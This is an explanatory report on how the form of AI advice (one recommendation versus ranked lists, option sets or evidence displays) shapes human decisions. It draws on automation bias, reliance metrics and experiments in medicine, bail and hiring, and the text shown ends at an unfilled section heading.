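# One recommendation or several options: how the form of AI advice changes human decisions

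## What a decision aid can show the person who decides

A decision aid helps a person make a choice but leaves the choice to them. Physicians use decision aids to find the cause of a symptom, judges use them to estimate whether a defendant will return to court, and pilots can use them to pick an airport when they have to divert. Organisations have often introduced these aids to reduce human error. For example, according to the NASA report *Automation*, the aviation industry and federal agencies pushed for more automated flight systems because many accidents trace back to human mistakes. Most recent aids use machine learning, in which a model finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict something about a new one.

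A decision aid can present the same predictions in different forms. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying under each of twelve treatment plans for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They gave three groups of physicians different advice based on these estimates. The first group saw the plan with the lowest estimated risk. The second saw the two or three plans with the lowest risk, as options to consider, and the third saw the one to three plans with the highest risk, as options to avoid.

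A single recommendation names one answer or action for the person to accept or reject. An option menu shows two or more candidates, ranked or unranked. A screen can also show things that fit neither term, as an example will illustrate.

### One patient, six displays

Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain that started three hours ago and has spread to his back. His electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, looks nearly normal, and a blood test for heart muscle damage is slightly above the usual range. The physician must decide on a likely cause and choose the next test or treatment. The obvious worry is a heart attack, and drugs that hinder clotting are a standard treatment for it. But suppose the man has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the main artery leaving the heart, and the model rates a heart attack as more likely.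 Those drugs could seriously harm him.

| Form of advice | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Risk score | Chance of a serious heart problem within 30 days: 22% |
| Single recommendation | Treat as a heart attack |
| Ranked list | 1. Heart attack; 2. Clot in the lung; 3. Aortic dissection; 4. Inflammation around the heart |
| Set of options | Aortic dissection, clot in the lung, heart attack (alphabetical) |
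| Recommendation with an explanation | Treat as a heart attack, because of the patient's age, chest pain and blood test |
| Evidence without a verdict | For whichever cause the physician selects, the findings that support it and the findings that count against it |

The risk score covers only one outcome, so the clinician learns nothing from it about the aorta. She has to think of the possible causes herself, decide whether 22 percent is high enough to act on, and choose the action. A hospital can take over the last two steps with a rule, such as admitting every patient above 20 percent, which turns the score into an explicit recommendation.

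A physician who accepts a single recommendation may have checked it against the patient or simply consented to it, and an observer would see the same click either way. To check a diagnosis properly, she has to think of what else could produce the same findings, though nothing on the screen prompts her to. Miller (2023) points out in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that when the advice comes without reasons, she has only the tool's general accuracy and her own expertise to go on. The general accuracy is the same for every patient, so it cannot help her recognise a patient for whom the tool is wrong.

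A ranked list gives the clinician possible diagnoses and does part of the comparing for her. Aortic dissection is third on the list, and she will consider it if she reads that far and takes the third entry seriously. If she stops at the first entry, the list works as a single recommendation. Miller counts ranked lists as recommendations, and expects that displaying probabilities could fix people on the most likely option much as naming it would.

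If a decision aid gives a doctor three possible diagnoses without ranking them, she knows that the cause is probably one of the three, but she has to compare them herself. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a set can make plain that several answers fit the available information. It can also direct a hurried doctor's attention to possibilities that she might otherwise consider only if she had seen similar cases lately. The paper also points out that a set alone doesn't show how credible each member is, so the doctor has to find her own way of choosing among them. A list of options to avoid, like the one in the sepsis study, leaves her with even more to do, because it rules out some actions and she has to come up with the right one herself.

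Adding an explanation to a recommendation gives her something else to check. She can see that the reasons on the screen leave out the man's back pain, which may be enough to make her doubt the advice. The explanation also splits her attention, since she has to reason about both the patient and the model. In Miller's account, the thing to be explained shifts from the symptoms to the machine's diagnosis. He particularly criticizes contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why this and not that?", because they compare each alternative only with the recommended answer. She could learn why the model diagnoses a heart attack rather than a dissection, but she would get no help in building the case for a dissection or in comparing it with a clot in the lung.

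When a tool offers evidence without a recommendation, the physician first proposes a cause. The tool then returns the findings for and against it, and she moves on to another cause if the first looks weak. Miller calls this evaluative AI and illustrates it with skin lesions. His prototype starts from seven possible diagnoses, highlights three likely ones, and lets the doctor open any of them. For one type of skin cancer, the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count as evidence for the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. His design therefore combines options with evidence, and only the final judgement is wholly the doctor's. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) takes up the same idea with explanations that present evidence instead of a recommendation.

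*Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of support for pilots, describes a simpler tool that guides pathologists to regions of an image that may contain a tumour without revealing how the model classified them. Its designers set the threshold to miss as little as possible, which leads to more false alarms. The study contrasts reasoning backward, where a person starts with a recommendation and looks for grounds to keep or drop it, with reasoning forward from the evidence. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two displays for medical emergencies. Both show the same relevant information about the patient, and one adds a recommendation. Even the simplest display of evidence involves choosing which findings to show, and a physician who never thinks of the aorta will not ask for the evidence on it. Miller recommends his approach for infrequent decisions that have high or moderate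 stakes and leave time to explore. The stakes in a crowded emergency department are high enough, but there may not be enough time.

### The 1978 scale

Engineers distinguished offering options from suggesting one well before hospitals used machine learning. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. They did not believe that anyone could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such work, so they proposed a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between operator and computer. Most later writers use a condensed version from 2000. At level 1 the human gets no assistance. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them down to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves,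 which is roughly what happens when a person approves a plan drafted by an AI agent. The higher levels progressively reduce the human's role, first to a limited time for a veto and finally to no role at all.

For the man with chest pain, level 2 would be every known cause of his symptoms, level 3 the set of three, and level 4 the advice to treat a heart attack. This match is imperfect because versions of the scale define level 3 differently. Workshop slides from GSAW (2020) describe a computer that gives options and suggests one of them, while the aviation safety site SKYbrary describes one that ranks the alternatives by priority. A short unranked set differs from both, because a physician could easily treat a list with one option marked, or a ranked list, as a single recommendation.

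The scale covers only the alternatives a machine offers and the actions it takes, so risk scores and evidence displays have no level of their own on it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) included them by separating four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. A risk score automates much of the analysis but none of the selection, whereas a recommendation automates the selection.

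*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) returns to Sheridan and Verplank's original three-page table, which contains detail that the condensed list left out. The table divides a decision into separate functions, including getting the options, selecting an action, approving it and starting it. Three of the physician's possible jobs appear there almost unchanged: generating options, comparing them to select one, and approving. But "approve" covers both a physician who has examined the advice and one who clicked to accept it without examining it, and much of the experimental work on AI advice depends on distinguishing the two.

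Johnson and colleagues also doubted that the levels can be ranked. If whoever gathers the options can filter them, and the person who receives them has no other way to learn what they are, it is unclear who holds the power, even though gathering options seems a lesser function than selecting among them. A physician can find other options by examining the patient and drawing on her training, but a lay user given a list of legal or financial options may not be able to.

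### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to take an answer as right because a machine produced it. In the chest-pain case, the physician notices the pain in the man's back, which fits a heart attack less well than a dissection, but gives the anti-clotting drugs anyway, assuming the system has taken it into account. People who rely on an aid to flag dangers may also stop looking for those it has not flagged. Miller connects automation bias with overreliance, which means following wrong advice. People also make the opposite error, rejecting a machine's correct answer when they would have accepted it from a colleague.

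Anchoring is the influence of an early piece of information on later judgement, and it can happen without a machine. If the ambulance crew mention a heart attack, the physician may interpret every later finding with that in mind, and the slightly raised blood test will seem to confirm it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, lists anchoring among the typical errors of unaided clinical reasoning, along with premature closure, which means ending the search once a plausible diagnosis has been found. He suggests that a system's output can also act as the anchor, with the clinician deferring to it whenever they disagree. He presents this as one end of a continuum, though, and does not claim to have observed a distinct group of clinicians who behave this way.

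Automation bias and anchoring would lead to the same wrong treatment here, but they call for different remedies. A warning that the tool makes mistakes might weaken automation bias, but the physician would still read "heart attack" first and could anchor on it. Asking for her own diagnosis before she sees the advice prevents her from anchoring on the tool's answer, though she could still anchor on her own.

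### Two expectations about menus

One argument for showing several options is that the person deciding has to use her own judgement. A physician who sees three possible causes can't simply agree with the aid; she has to choose, which involves some comparison. Miller expects a set of likely options to reduce fixation, the habit of looking for support for one hypothesis without considering others, because no single answer stands out. He adds that the list can include a cause the physician had not thought of. He also cites research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, in which experts use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options and then test these one at a time. On that view, a list of options fits the way experts already work. Sivaraman and colleagues add that when the model is fallible, showing more options raises the chance that at least some of the advice is right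 and gives physicians more room to apply their own assessment.

There are also reasons to expect a menu of options to make decisions worse. Each extra option takes thought, and Sánchez cites an estimate that working memory holds about four chunks of information, which limits how many diagnoses a clinician can weigh under time pressure. Miller grants that a recommendation reduces what a person has to consider and that his own alternative is unlikely to lower the mental load. A menu of three causes with one right answer shows two wrong ones that the model rated as plausible. The model still determines which causes the menu includes. If the menu had left out the dissection, a physician who carefully compared the remaining two causes would have been wrong whichever one they chose. In a missing-option error like this, the right answer is not on the menu and the person does not supply it.

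Simple arithmetic shows where the two expectations differ. Let C be the menu's coverage, the share of cases in which it includes the right answer. If the physician picks the right answer with probability p when it is on the menu, and supplies it herself with probability q when it is missing, she is right with probability C × p + (1 − C) × q. Let A be the probability that a single recommendation is right. If she accepts it with probability r when it is right, and replaces it with the right answer with probability s when it is wrong, she is right with probability A × r + (1 − A) × s.

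Suppose, with invented figures, that a single recommendation is right for 70 patients in 100, and that a clinician accepts 95 percent of the right recommendations and corrects 20 percent of the wrong ones. She reaches the right answer for 72.5 patients in 100. Now suppose that a menu of options contains the right answer for 90 patients in 100, and that she finds the right answer 10 percent of the time when the menu omits it. She does better with the menu only if, when it contains the right answer, she picks that answer in at least about four cases out of five. People who favour menus expect her to pick well, because comparing options sharpens judgement, and to correct few wrong single recommendations, because seeing one answer makes it harder to consider others. Sceptics expect distracting options to make her pick less well, and expect the menu to make her less likely to find answers outside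 it.

In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), an interview study in intensive care, one doctor was uncomfortable with a system that recommends an action and wanted to see the data and decide alone. The same doctor also worried that a system offering three options might leave out a better one: "now I'm just thinking about those three options." Other participants thought colleagues would take up a recommendation more readily if it was worded as "options available to you" than as "you should do this". They may well be right, but greater uptake helps only when the advice is good. A test of either the doctor's worry or the other participants' expectation therefore has to count cases with good advice separately from cases with bad advice.

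## Measuring whether people rely on advice appropriately

Much of the earlier research on advice looked for ways to make people accept more of it. But the acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of how good their decisions are. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ten yes-or-no decisions, in which an AI gives the right answer seven times and a person accepts its advice seven times. All ten of her decisions are right if she accepts exactly the seven right answers, but only four are right if she accepts the three wrong answers and four of the right ones. Someone who accepts seven in ten but can't tell good advice from bad will be right 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 70 percent if she accepted everything.

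Accuracy alone can also hide differences in how people rely on advice. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who accept half of this AI's advice at random and get half their decisions right. One change to the display makes them accept only 30 percent of the advice, all of it correct. Another makes them accept 90 percent and reject only correct advice. Accuracy rises to 60 percent in both cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of decisions in which people relied appropriately by 2.1 percentage points with one kind of advice and 3.8 with another. But the effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. If a model is usually right, people can improve their score just by accepting more of its advice, right or wrong.

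### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Splitting the acceptance rate into right and wrong advice helps, but Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that it still doesn't show whether the advice changed anything. If a physician has already settled on a heart attack when the tool suggests one, nobody can tell whether she relied on the tool or on herself. They therefore ask people for a first answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. They keep only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, and calculate two fractions:

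- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right and she switched to it, divided by all cases where she was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong and she kept her answer, divided by all cases where she was right and the advice was wrong.

A low RAIR means underreliance and a low RSR means overreliance. Someone who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

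In an invented set of 100 yes-or-no decisions, the person and the AI are both right in 58, only the AI is right in 22, only the person is right in 12, and both are wrong in 8. Two groups work through these cases and keep their first answer whenever the AI agrees with it. When only the AI is right, group A switches to the AI's answer in 20 of the 22 cases and group B in 14. When only the person is right, group A switches in 9 of the 12 cases and group B in 3.

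| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's | 95 | 83 |
| RAIR | 20/22 = 91% | 14/22 = 64% |
| RSR | 3/12 = 25% | 9/12 = 75% |
| Correct final answers | 58 + 20 + 3 = 81 | 58 + 14 + 9 = 81 |

Both groups end with 81 correct answers. Group A gave up three quarters of the right answers that the AI disputed, while group B rejected more than a third of the AI's corrections. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses the switch fraction, the share of all disagreements in which people move to the AI's answer. It is 85 percent for group A and 50 percent for group B, but it counts both switches to right answers and switches to wrong ones.

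Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person with the AI does better than either would alone. Both groups narrowly meet this standard, since the AI alone gets 80 right and the person alone gets 70. But suppose a hospital uses the same tool on patients for whom it is less accurate, so that only the AI is right in 12 cases and only the person is right in 22. If both groups keep switching at the same rates, group A falls to about 74 correct and group B rises to about 82. A hospital that had compared only the groups' earlier accuracy would not have seen this difference coming.

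The two fractions can also move in opposite directions in real experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features mattered, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation.

Papers use different names for these outcomes. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a person who drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one shows "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. "Omission" and "commission" are more confusing because the same word can mean different things. In research on cockpit automation, an omission error usually means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error means following the aid's wrong instruction. In medicine, an omission is more often a failure to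 give needed care, and a commission is care that did harm. If a tool wrongly advises against scanning the aorta of the man with chest pain and the physician orders no scan, she has made a commission error in the automation sense and an omission error in the medical sense. Some writers also call it an omission when the AI's own output leaves something out, so readers have to check the definition before comparing counts.

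### Sensitivity and the criterion

Group A might have accepted more wrong advice than group B because it was worse at spotting it, or because it was readier to accept anything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It describes an observer who says yes whenever the evidence passes some threshold. The hit rate H is the share of real signals to which she says yes, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of non-signals to which she says yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

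d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the observer tells signals from non-signals. The criterion c measures how much evidence she needs before saying yes, and a positive c means she is cautious about saying it. Both formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for signals and non-signals.

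Researchers can apply signal detection theory to the task itself, where a yes might mean that the patient has the disease. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) does this to measure how a recommendation shifts the evidence threshold. They can also apply it to the advice, so that a yes means accepting it. In cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, H is then the RAIR and FA is 1 minus the RSR. Group B is better at telling right advice from wrong, with a d′ of 1.02 against 0.66 for group A. Group A makes up for this by switching to the AI's answer more readily (its c is −1.0, against 0.16 for group B), which helps because the AI is right in 22 of the 34 disagreements.

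*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrests. When the AI disagreed with people's first judgement, they adopted its answer in only 34 percent of cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80 percent of cases where it was wrong. The paper compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the advice, breaks the tie. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71 percent of cases where it was right and rejected its answer in 47 percent of cases where it was wrong. Overall, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the advice.

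Berger and colleagues attribute the weaker results of advice partly to poor discrimination and partly to people's reluctance to use it. The pooled rates point mainly to reluctance. With these rates, the formulas above give nearly the same d′ for people with advice (about 0.43) and tie-breakers (about 0.48), but c is 0.63 for people with advice and −0.31 for tie-breakers. These are rough estimates, because pooling ten datasets can distort both numbers.

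### Comparison with a rational decision-maker

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in earlier work. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. But when researchers counted the errors in such experiments, they found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which would mean people relied on it too much.

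Guo and colleagues measure separately how often a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from hers and whether she does so in the right cases. They compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and knows how likely each answer is to be right. If this decision-maker had to follow the same source every time, she would choose the better one and get 80 cases right in the invented example, which is the baseline. If she could always tell from the details of the case which answer to believe, she would get 92 right, because both answers are wrong in the other 8. Combining the two answers can therefore add at most 12 correct cases.

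Next they work out how well she would do if she had to switch exactly as often as the real people did. Group A switched in 29 disagreements. The best 29 switches include all 22 in which the AI is right and 7 in which it is wrong, which gives 85 correct. Group A therefore lost 7 cases by switching too often (the reliance loss) and 4 by switching in the wrong cases (the discrimination loss). Group B switched 17 times, and the best 17 switches would have given 87 correct. Group B lost 5 cases by switching too rarely and 6 by switching in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues would divide each loss by 12 to compare experiments.

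Group B now has the larger discrimination loss despite its higher d′, because d′ adjusts for how often people switch, while the loss is a count of correct answers. Group A kept its own answer in only five disagreements, so it had few chances to keep it in the wrong cases. Designers can use d′ to measure how skilled people are at judging advice, and the loss to measure how many more answers people would get right with better judgement at the current rate of switching.

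Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI that was consistently better at it than they were. Even the rational decision-maker gained little from the human answers, so the experiment had little chance of showing an advantage from combining them with the AI's. In another, people answered questions from the US law school admission test and did better with the AI than either did alone. The original researchers suspected that explanations had brought no improvement because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions hurt it far more, so they suggest designing explanations that help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail. Their benchmark is generous because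 it treats the details of each observed case as if they revealed who was right, but they reached the same conclusions with a stricter version.

### Accuracy with a menu

RAIR and RSR do not carry over easily to option menus. If a physician's first diagnosis is on a list of five, the list neither confirms nor contradicts it, so it is unclear whether keeping that diagnosis counts as relying on herself. The earlier formula for menus avoids this problem, because it needs no first answer:

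accuracy = coverage × P(picks the right option, if listed) + (1 − coverage) × P(finds it, if not listed)

Suppose a short list contains the right diagnosis for 80 patients in 100. The physician picks it for 72 of them, or 90 percent, and works out the right diagnosis herself for 4 of the other 20, so she is right for 76 patients. A longer list contains the right diagnosis for 95 patients. She picks it for 76 of them, or 80 percent, and diagnoses none of the other 5 correctly. She is again right for 76 patients, even though the longer list contains the right diagnosis for 15 more.

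The mix of her errors changed, however. With the short list, she made 16 missing-option errors and chose a wrong option from the list 8 times. With the long list, she made 5 missing-option errors and chose a wrong option 19 times.

This could happen in two ways. The extra options may distract her in cases she would have got right with the short list. The 15 newly covered patients may also be hard ones, since a model tends to rank the right diagnosis low when the case is unusual, and she may not recognise it even when it is on the list. An experiment on menus therefore needs to report coverage and both probabilities. The same applies to conformal prediction sets, which designers build to reach a chosen coverage. The method fixes coverage, but the two probabilities still depend on the person.

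### Recording a first answer

Schemmer and colleagues needed every participant to answer once before seeing the advice. Researchers call this the judge-advisor design, where the "judge" is the person making the decision. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used it in *More Isn't Always Better*, where crowdworkers predicted people's incomes, reoffending and dating choices. Participants gave a prediction and their confidence in it, read the AI's advice and the reasons for it, and then gave a final prediction.

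The design shows who changed their mind and in which direction. However, Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings nobody makes a decision before seeing the advice, and that people may anchor on their own first guess. Someone who has just committed to an answer may also defend it, which would lower the RAIR and raise the RSR. In the experiment on predicting rearrest that Guo and colleagues used for their third reanalysis, some participants gave an estimate before seeing the AI's, and others saw the case and the AI's estimate from the start. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates between the two groups.

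The alternative is to show the advice together with the case and compare people who get it with people who don't. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomly chose the bail hearings at which a judge received a bail recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores for the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change.

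Wrong decisions are harder to measure here than in a laboratory, because nobody learns what a person held to cash bail would have done if simply released. Researchers can get around this by randomly choosing the hearings in which the judge sees the advice. The number of people who would stay out of trouble if released should then be about the same with and without advice. Subtracting the people who were released and did stay out of trouble from that number gives the number on whom the judge imposed bail needlessly. The number who would stay out of trouble is unknown, but it cancels when researchers compare the two groups. They can therefore learn whether the advice reduced errors without knowing the error rate or asking judges for a decision before they see the advice. But they can't tell in which hearings the advice changed the judge's mind.

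### Planted errors and the length of the series

Researchers usually decide how often the AI will be wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba chose models that were right in exactly 35 of 50 test cases, so that the advice would be imperfect but reasonably reliable. The model that Schemmer and colleagues used to detect fake hotel reviews was 86 percent accurate, but they picked each participant's 16 reviews so that it was right about only 8.

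At the model's natural error rate, each participant would have seen about two pieces of wrong advice. People judged only about 55 percent of the reviews correctly unaided, so each would have supplied roughly one case for the RSR, too few to measure anything about that person. With eight wrong answers, each supplied four or five.

Because half the advice in this experiment was wrong, the accuracy figures do not describe real use. The participants who saw advice without explanations had a RAIR of 30 percent and an RSR of 72 percent, and their accuracy barely moved, from 55.5 to 53.9 percent. Rejecting most of the advice did little harm because so much of it was wrong. If the same people had used the model at its natural accuracy of 86 percent, and their errors were unrelated to its errors, those rates would have given them about 65 percent accuracy, compared with 86 percent if they had accepted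 all the advice.

This calculation also assumes that people would keep accepting advice at the same rates, which is doubtful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people soon relied too much on a highly accurate aid and too little on a poor one. Someone who sees an error in every other case has reason to check each one, but if errors come once in fifty cases, she may have stopped checking by the time one appears. An experiment with frequent errors therefore probably makes people look more careful than they would be at work.

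The number of cases also matters. In a short series, the tool is still unfamiliar, and an obvious error in the second case could affect how people treat the rest. In a long series, people can learn how reliable the tool is, especially if they find out which answers were right, but they can also tire and begin to accept advice without reading it. An experiment with 16 cases and no feedback, like the one on hotel reviews, provides little evidence about how a physician uses a system in her second year with it.

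### Do people and AI do better together?

Complementarity means that a person and an AI decide better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with an AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

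The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). The estimate for tasks such as writing or making images was positive but could have been due to chance. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, both with an AI that was 73 percent accurate. People sorting pictures of birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. The researchers' explanation is that people who know a task well also know when to trust themselves.

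These averages combine very different experiments. Nearly all the variation in the results comes from differences between the studies rather than chance, and much of that variation remains unexplained. The analysis includes only tasks that a person and an AI can each do alone.

The experiments predate most work with large language models, but newer evidence gives a similar result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some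 of the data may be wrong. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. In the new one, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the studies differed in many other ways, so the explanations may not be the cause.

Complementarity does occur in individual experiments with current models. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who decided how much stock to order with a language model's advice scored 0.534 on average. The better of the people and the model working separately scored 0.484, and both had a conventional ordering algorithm's recommendation to start from.

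The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments by the type of task, the type of AI and whether the AI gave explanations or confidence figures, among other things. It did not compare them by whether the advice named one answer or listed several, so it does not directly show how that choice affects decisions.

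## One recommendation: acceptance and missed errors

When a radiologist reads a mammogram without help, she searches the image, considers what each finding could mean and settles on an answer. If the screen already shows an answer, she may start from it, look for signs that it fits and stop searching once she finds some. Checking an answer is usually quicker than working one out, and it does no harm when the answer is right, but if the answer is wrong, she has no judgement of her own to compare it with.

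Eye-tracking offers some direct evidence that people search less. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report, the median reader's detection rate for cancers fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly suggested that there was none. The radiologists also fixated less on these cases and spent less time looking at them. Part of this may be because an AI that misses a cancer gives the reader no spot to look at.

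### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

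| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experienced radiologists did much better than inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but about the same when it was right. Even so, the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, correctly graded fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. If these rates apply to the 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62 percent right overall and the very experienced about 71 percent, compared with 70 percent for someone who accepted every suggestion.

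The advice probably caused less of this fall than the experiment suggests. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings without AI, so the 12 mammograms may have been harder to begin with. The researchers also chose where the simulated aid erred, whereas a real model's errors tend to follow some pattern that its users could learn. The radiologists did not have months to get used to the system, either. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the study's journal, notes that the radiologists read faster as the session went on, which could reflect practice or less checking. Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments like this one as sources of hypotheses, not as proof of harm in practice.

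Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) did measure unaided accuracy in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. In Sweden, 259 primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed 21 pictures of children's eardrums, then immediately diagnosed them again with an invented AI. The AI showed probabilities for the possible diagnoses, so its advice was closer to a ranked list than to a single answer. The diagnosis it rated most probable was right for 18 pictures and wrong for 3.

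Accuracy rose from 67 to 83 percent when the AI's favourite was right and fell from 41 to 25 percent when it was wrong. The final gap between right and wrong advice was 58 points, but 26 of those points existed before anyone saw the advice, because the pictures with wrong advice were harder. The remaining effect is still large. Participants gave up 174 of the 322 right answers that the AI contradicted and kept the other 46 percent, which is the RSR. Some of them may have changed their minds for reasons other than the advice, and the study can't rule this out because nobody looked at the pictures twice without advice.

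Dratsch suggested in the RSNA release that showing the probability of each answer might reduce automation bias. Hedman and colleagues' display did show probabilities, and people still lost many of their right answers. We can't tell whether the probabilities helped, because there was no version that named only one diagnosis. Experience did not offer much protection either. On the pictures with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 56 to 36 percent among physicians with at least 11 years of practice and from 35 to 17 percent among students. The two groups lost about the same number of percentage points, but for students this was half of their original right answers.

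Experts did better in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, with and without AI markings. Some of the AI's false alarms marked normal variations that can resemble an aneurysm, such as an artery that divides and then rejoins. On scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers found nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

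With so few readers, one unusually careful expert could account for much of this difference. A false alarm may also be the easiest kind of error for an expert to catch, because it marks a spot she can inspect and recognise, whereas if the AI misses a cancer, she has to search the whole image. Other evidence suggests that expertise reduces the problem without removing it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test with deliberately altered cases, in which the least experienced radiologists showed automation bias in 41.7 percent of cases and the most experienced in 30 percent. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

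### Five experiments on choosing job candidates

In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) compared people who had advice with people who had none. They decided at random which cases would come with wrong advice, so that it would not fall mainly on harder cases. In five experiments, 1,403 students and personnel staff played a recruiter hiring a head of quality management. Each judged 16 résumés as suitable or unsuitable. Half of the candidates met the criteria, and 75 percent of the advice was right.

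| Participants and conditions | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 45 seconds per résumé | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| Personnel staff, 45 seconds | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |
| Students, 60 seconds | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Students, no time limit | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Students, some with bar charts explaining the advice | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

People followed wrong advice in 37 to 44 percent of cases. Without advice they made the same mistake in about 30 percent of cases, so the advice added 9 to 12 percentage points of error. Participants also rejected right advice in 22 to 29 percent of cases. No group with advice averaged above 75 percent, the score they would have gotten by accepting all of it.

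The wrong advice harmed the decisions of personnel staff as much as those of students, even with unlimited time. In the first two experiments, the researchers told some participants that a new colleague had screened the résumés and others that software had. Students did slightly better with the colleague's advice, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' attitudes and experience. Personnel staff showed no clear difference. People who see an answer before forming their own may therefore go along with it whatever its source, which fits anchoring at least as well as a special deference to machines.

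On average, participants rated wrong advice as less useful and trustworthy than right advice. But those who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as participants rated right advice they had followed, so they seem not to have noticed the error. Explanations in the last three experiments did not help people recognise wrong advice.

### How the balance depends on the error rate

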